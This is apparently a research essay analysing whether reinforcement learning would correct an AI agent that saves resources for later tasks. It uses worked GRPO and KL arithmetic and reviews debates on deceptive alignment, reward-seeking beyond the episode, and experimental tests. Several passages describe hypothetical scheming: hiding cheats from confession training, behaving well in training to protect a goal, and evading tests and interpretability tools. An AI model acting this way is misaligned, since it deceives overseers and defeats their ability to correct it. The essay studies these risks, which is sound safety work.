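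Reduced spending would be much easier to detect than lost reward. On the easy task from the worked example, saving 18 of the 100 units lowers the chance of passing by only 0.019. Researchers would need about 1,150 attempts at each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level. If spending has a standard deviation of 20 units across attempts, they would need only about 20 attempts at each version to detect the saving.

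Experimenters could also vary the probability of a later task. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a similar design for the prisoner's dilemma, comparing games in which a die roll decides whether play continues with games of a known length. If each leftover unit is worth 0.005 to the policy when the later task happens, the stopping rule predicts savings of 0, 18 and 48 units on the easy task at probabilities of 0%, 30% and 100%. On the hard task, it predicts saving only when the later task is certain. An agent that just took the mention of leftovers as a hint to be thrifty would be unlikely to match these numbers.

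A further version could test for such a hint more directly by again mentioning that leftovers carry over, but giving the later task more budget than it could use. An agent that cared about the later task would then have no reason to save, while one responding to the hint might save anyway.

Even a clear difference could have an innocent cause. If both tasks come from the same user, an agent that saves for the second may be trying to help that user overall. The researchers could make the later task a stranger's, or assign it to another copy of the model, and see in which cases the agent still saves. They would also need a version in which both scores count, to check that the agent can save when saving is rewarded. Wang and Xu's results suggest that many models would fail this check on programming tasks. For those models, finding no difference in the main comparison would be weak evidence about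 whether they care what happens later.

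## Would training correct a policy that saves?

Suppose an experiment showed that a model still in training saves for later tasks. Under the stopping rule, it would lose 0.019 of expected reward on the easy task if each leftover unit were worth 0.0015 to the policy. Training can correct the habit only if this loss affects how the model's parameters are updated. Even then, the update might change the weight the model gives to later tasks, or only its behavior on tasks like this one.

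### From a reward gap to an update

GRPO uses the rewards of individual rollouts, and on this task each reward is 1 or 0. Suppose it samples a group of eight attempts. In four, the agent stops at 82 units and has a 3.7% chance of failing each time. In the other four, it uses all 100 units and has a 1.8% chance. All eight attempts pass in about 80% of such groups. Every advantage is then zero, so the group has no effect on the model. In their analysis of how reinforcement learning removes unwanted behaviour and how it can fail to, Brown, Kirch and colleagues point out that small groups with coarse rewards often produce no update for this reason.

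Now suppose one attempt fails. The average reward is 7/8, so the failed attempt has an advantage of −7/8 and each of the others has +1/8. If the agent saved in the failed attempt, the advantages of the four saving attempts add up to −1/2 and those of the four spending attempts to +1/2, so the update makes saving less likely. If it spent everything in that attempt, the signs are reversed and the update makes saving more likely. With these failure rates, the update discourages saving in about 13% of groups and encourages it in about 6%.

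Averaged over all groups, the total for the saving attempts is −0.038, or twice the reward gap. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO usually does, triples the push in a group with one failure but has no effect in a group with no failures.

A group in which every attempt saves the same amount also gives no signal about saving, even if some attempts fail, because it contains no attempt that spent more. Let $s$ be the share of attempts in which the policy saves, and suppose a single parameter $z$ sets the log-odds of saving. The expected reward is $0.982 - 0.019s$, and its slope is

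$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = -0.019\, s(1-s).$$

The slope is never positive, so the expected update never makes saving more likely. But the slope is 25 times smaller when the policy saves 99% of the time than when it saves half the time, and it is zero when the policy always saves. In this model, reducing how often the policy saves from 99% to 50% takes about eight times as many steps as reducing it from 90% to 50%.

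A real agent's stopping point would vary between attempts, which helps training correct a policy that saves. An attempt that stops at 86 units passes 1.2 percentage points more often than one that stops at 78, so training can raise the agent's usual stopping point even if the agent never spends the full budget.

### Six hundred attempts of each kind

Somebody who wanted to tell the two behaviours apart from their scores would need a lot of data. For the gap to equal two standard errors, the number of attempts of each kind has to be

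$$n \approx \frac{2^2\,(0.963 \times 0.037 + 0.982 \times 0.018)}{0.019^2} \approx 590,$$

or roughly 600. (Even then, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, which is why an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 1,150.) A training batch may contain only a few attempts at any one task, so no single batch would reveal the difference.

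However, the algorithm applies every update, whether or not the effect is statistically significant. Random pushes for and against saving tend to cancel, while the small average push against it adds up. After 150 groups of eight, the expected total push is 5.7 against saving, with a standard deviation of 2.8. After 1,500 groups, it is 57, with a standard deviation of 9. These totals assume that the policy hardly changes over those updates, but they show why a bias too small to detect in one batch can still shape a model over a long run.

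Smaller gaps take many more attempts to detect. A policy with an $m$ of 0.005 loses 0.132 on the hard task, and detecting that loss would take about 110 attempts of each kind. On the task whose returns level off just as the budget runs out, a policy with an $m$ of 0.0015 loses only 0.011, which would take about 6,000.

Training may also fail to correct saving on easy tasks if developers drop tasks that the model has nearly mastered. The remaining tasks are harder, and a policy with a low $m$ spends its whole budget on them anyway. But all tasks share the same parameters, so an update from a hard task could weaken a habit of saving on easy ones.

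### How much slack is left?

Carlsmith compares training with little slack to a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind. Training with a lot of slack is more like a firm whose employees can drink at lunch and pursue their own projects, as long as they make some money now and then. He says he has no good way to make the distinction much more precise.

In one common kind of training it can be made exact for a simple choice. Developers often deduct a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the reward gap is $\Delta$, and the choice is simply whether to save, training settles where

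$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\, e^{-\Delta/\beta},$$

with $s_0$ the share of attempts in which the policy saved at the start. Suppose that share is 90% and $\beta$ is 0.02. With a gap of 0.019, the policy ends up saving in 78% of attempts, however long training continues. With a gap of 0.132 it ends up at about 1%. The same training leaves a good deal of slack for cheap saving and almost none for expensive saving.

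Without such a penalty, slack depends more on how long training lasts. Carlsmith suggests that developers may be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data, and that there currently seems to be more of it in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, where a model learns to predict text. In the arithmetic above, ten times as many attempts reveal a gap about a third as large.

He leans towards less slack because it makes the resulting model easier to predict. But even training without any slack can't separate two goals that earn the same reward. If the only gold things in training are coins, a model whose goal is gold in general scores as well as one whose goal is coins. Similarly, a policy with an $m$ of 0.003 can keep its tendency to save for later if all its training tasks are like the hard one, where it never saves.

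### Does a slightly longer-term goal cost reward?

David Wheaton thinks ordinary training is enough to keep models from developing long-term goals. In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest on AI risk, he put the chance of deceptive alignment in transformative AI below 1% by default. In deceptive alignment, which is close to what Carlsmith calls scheming, a model with the wrong goal behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later.

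Wheaton argues from the fact that gradient descent takes small steps, each in the direction that most improves performance locally. Suppose a step makes a model's goals reach slightly further ahead. The model has no reason yet to behave well for the sake of the distant future, because its developers will still be overseeing it when its slightly longer horizon ends. The change only gives it a second priority that competes with immediate reward, so training pushes back. He adds that long-term goals and an understanding of being in training lead to deception only when combined, so a small increase in either one alone brings no extra reward through deception.

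The stopping rule supports part of this, since a policy that starts to save when saving reduces reward does earn less. But the rule also implies that the competition is weakest when the goal first appears. On the easy task, an $m$ below 0.0007 changes nothing, because even the hundredth unit earns more than that. On the task with levelled-off returns, the loss grows with the square of $m$, so a policy with a tenth of the concern loses a hundredth as much, or about 0.0001. Apart from the small loss from thinking about the future, training would hardly weaken a faint concern for later. It wouldn't strengthen one either, so Wheaton's argument better supports a limit on how strong such a goal can become than the claim that it could never start.

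A commenter argued separately that once a model can make good long-range predictions, many long-term goals may score as well as the goal it already has, since any of them would give it a reason to do well in training. Wheaton asked in reply why a model would build a second goal instead of improving the first. He expects a model to have a good idea of what its developers want before it has any long-term goals, because pre-training gives it concepts such as following instructions, and developers can tell it what they want from the start. If the model adopts that as its goal early, switching to a long-term goal would do little to improve its performance in training.

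### When long-term goals raise the score

Evan Hubinger reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited 2022 talk, he starts with a model that pursues rough stand-ins for what its developers want, such as reaching gold coins in a game. As training continues, the model learns a lot about the world, including how its own training works. Its information about what the developers want is then more accurate than its stand-in goals, and any change that makes it use that information will raise its score.

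One such change is to give the model a goal of getting gold coins over all future time. The model can then infer that doing what training rewards for now is the best way to get coins in the long run. Hubinger considers this a short, simple modification because the model can use planning abilities it already has. Making the model's goal match what the developers want takes many small corrections, and each mistake along the way lowers its reward.

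Suppose a model with a flawed goal passes a task 70% of the time but understands it well enough to pass 74% of the time. If a long-term goal leads the model to use everything it knows, that goal adds 0.04 of reward. The model would also use its whole budget, since holding back 20 units would lower its score and could lead training to change its goal. From then on, its score would be the same whether its long-term goal was to get coins, stamps or anything else, so training would not favor one of these goals over another.

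Wheaton considers a goal that extends slightly further into the future and finds that it loses reward, while Hubinger considers one that extends far enough to make good behaviour worthwhile and finds that it gains reward. Carlsmith notes that, naively, gradient descent could get from the first goal to the second only through a series of tiny changes that each improve the reward. He doubts that some of the usual stories meet this condition. For example, no tiny change to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him devoted to the far future.

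But he doesn't rule out such a path. A network has an enormous number of parameters, and people have been wrong before about what small improvements can't reach, as when they claimed that eyes couldn't evolve. He also describes an easier route, in which a long-term drive might arise among many others for unrelated reasons and start to motivate good performance. Training could then strengthen it a little at a time because doing so raises the reward.

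Robert Kirk, in the comments on Hubinger's talk, questioned whether making goals long-term is as simple as it would have to be for the argument to work. The model has to be able to plan far ahead, and many useful habits are tied to a time in the task. "Start wrapping up" is useful only near the end of an episode, so removing its time limit doesn't turn it into a plan for next year. An agent's habit of keeping 20 units for its final check is similar. Kirk called this part of his case sketchy because he couldn't think of a good example.

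Kirk had a stronger objection to the supposed gap between what the model understands and what it aims at. If a model learns what its developers want because that knowledge helps it choose actions, then its goals already draw on that knowledge as it improves, and the gap may never form. If a gap does form, changing the goal to what the developers want might be as easy as making the old goal long-term. Kirk still thought deceptive alignment was very possible, but less likely than Hubinger suggested.

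Hubinger accepts that a deceptive model has one disadvantage because it needs extra steps of reasoning to get from its own goal to good behaviour. Training that favours speed would count against it, but he expects developers to move away from such training because it produces models that generalise worse. Since then, many developers have adopted length penalties, which discourage reasoning about the distant future but also reward leaving tokens unused. These penalties could therefore reinforce a policy that saves tokens for later, even while discouraging it from reasoning about why to save them.

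Asked for numbers, Hubinger guessed a probability of about 90% that reinforcement learning in complex environments, scaled up indefinitely, would eventually produce deceptive alignment, and asked readers not to take the figure too seriously. Wheaton's figure of less than 1% is far lower, but it is for the first transformative systems, so the two don't directly contradict each other. Both depend mainly on what a model would learn first. A model that saves for later would be evidence against Wheaton, who expects training to prevent long-term goals. It would be weaker support for Hubinger, whose argument predicts that a model with a long-term goal and a good understanding of training will spend its resources on the current task.

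### Offering the model a trade

Carlsmith relies less on the accidental effects of training. He proposes trades between gold coins now and more coins later, which would create a difference in reward that training could act on where ordinary tasks create none.

On the hard task, a policy with an $m$ of 0.0015 spends everything, so training never penalises its concern for later. Suppose the developers announce that every leftover unit will become three units in a later task. If the policy values leftover units in proportion, its $m$ rises to 0.0045, which is more than the 0.0037 that the hundredth unit adds to expected reward, so it saves 20 units and loses 0.082 of expected reward. About 280 attempts of each kind would be enough to tell saving from spending, and the average update is over four times as large as on the easy task.

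The developers have to keep the later task's score out of the first task's update, or saving might earn more reward. They also have to vary the offers, because a model trained only on offers about compute could learn to refuse those and still save money or credentials. Penalising every kind of thrift may produce an agent that wastes its users' money.

Timing matters most, because a model that understands training may refuse the trade to keep its goal. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about correcting the model before then. A beyond-episode goal that doesn't yet make the model play along with training will often lead it to waste effort on things that earn no reward, so even ordinary training tends to weaken the goal. Whether it does so reliably depends on the slack and on how varied the offers are. He also considers that a model might acquire its long-term goal only after it understands training,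 for instance by reflecting on its various drives and deciding what it really wants. There would then be no safe period in which to offer the trade.

### When one episode can't affect another

A model can also avoid losing reward because its tasks never give it anything useful to do for later. The 2026 LessWrong post on models that seek reward within or beyond the episode argues that this is roughly true today. When episodes are isolated, a model that wants more reward for all its copies has few ways to help them by giving up its own, so training puts little or no pressure on that goal, and the model can keep it without hiding anything.

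The pressure grows when episodes interact, as when several instances share a codebase and receive separate scores. Episodes also interact in a training method called confessions, where the model gets a separate episode after its main task and earns reward for an honest account of what it did. A model that had found a way to cheat might leave it out of the confession so that developers wouldn't fix the loophole and later copies could use it. The model would be saving only an opportunity, but it would still accept a lower score on the confession so that later copies could earn more reward.

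The post tentatively divides near-future reward-seeking models as follows:

| What the model wants, and how it behaves in training | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Reward beyond the episode, without protecting that goal from training | 20% |
| Reward beyond the episode, protecting the goal by behaving well in training | 25% |
| Reward on the current episode only | 55% |

The post favours the last group for four main reasons. Near-future models probably won't protect their goals very well, their idea of "self" is probably easy to change, and training will probably include some interaction between episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly sees itself as a single instance. The post adds that the update needed may be small, because both kinds of model want reward and training only has to change whose reward they want. A model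 that wants reward for its copies will have chances to help them during training, take some, and lose reward for it. A model that wants paperclips has no such chances to act on its goal, because it can't get paperclips during training.

Other considerations suggest that a model may develop goals that extend beyond the episode. The text it is trained on before reinforcement learning tends to refer to an AI by its model name, as though all its instances were one thing. A model that protects its goal is also more likely to pass the tests developers run before release.

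These judgements cover only models whose final goal is reward. Of these, only the 20% would be expected to save openly. The 25% would spend in training to protect their goal, and the 55% would have no use for anything left over. If the estimates are right, a reward-seeking model that spends its full budget has roughly a one in three chance (25 out of 80) of wanting something beyond the episode.

### What the correction could leave behind

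Suppose training does correct the agent, and it now uses all 100 units on the easy task. Training could have produced this behavior in several ways.

Training may have lowered the value the policy puts on leftover units, though not necessarily to zero. On the easy task, the policy stops saving once its $m$ falls from 0.0015 to 0.0007. After that it loses no reward, so about half of the original value can remain. Such a policy would save less of every kind of resource than before, and it would start saving again if the leftovers became valuable enough.

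Training may reduce saving only in the situations it covers. The policy may have learned to use its compute on programming tasks and nothing more general. Brown and colleagues warn that an update on particular inputs may not carry over to others, so that one form of a behaviour disappears while others remain. Developers could test for this by giving the agent a resource that never appeared in training. If it spends its whole token budget on code but still holds back money on a purchasing task, and scores lower as a result, the correction was narrow.

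After training, the policy may value later use as much as before but spend everything on the current task because it has learned that saving tends to trigger a training update. Hubinger expects something similar when developers find a deceptive model and retrain it, because becoming more cautious about when to act on its goal is a smaller change for the model than giving the goal up. Such a policy would refuse to trade current reward for later resources, even on very generous terms, as long as it thought the choice could affect its training. It might accept the same trade if it thought the choice couldn't.

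The third possibility is therefore the hardest to tell from the first. To tell them apart, developers would have to make the same offer twice and change only whether the model believes its answer will lead to an update. A policy with a weaker concern for later should respond to the size of the offer, so it should choose the same way both times. A policy that spends to protect its goal should save only when it believes no update will follow.

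A model that is good at recognising tests could spend in both versions, and Hubinger expects tests of this kind to stop working as models improve. He is more hopeful about tools that examine a model's internal workings, provided developers use them before a deceptive model exists that could hide from them. If developers wait and then train against whatever the tools detect, he expects the model to get better at hiding it.
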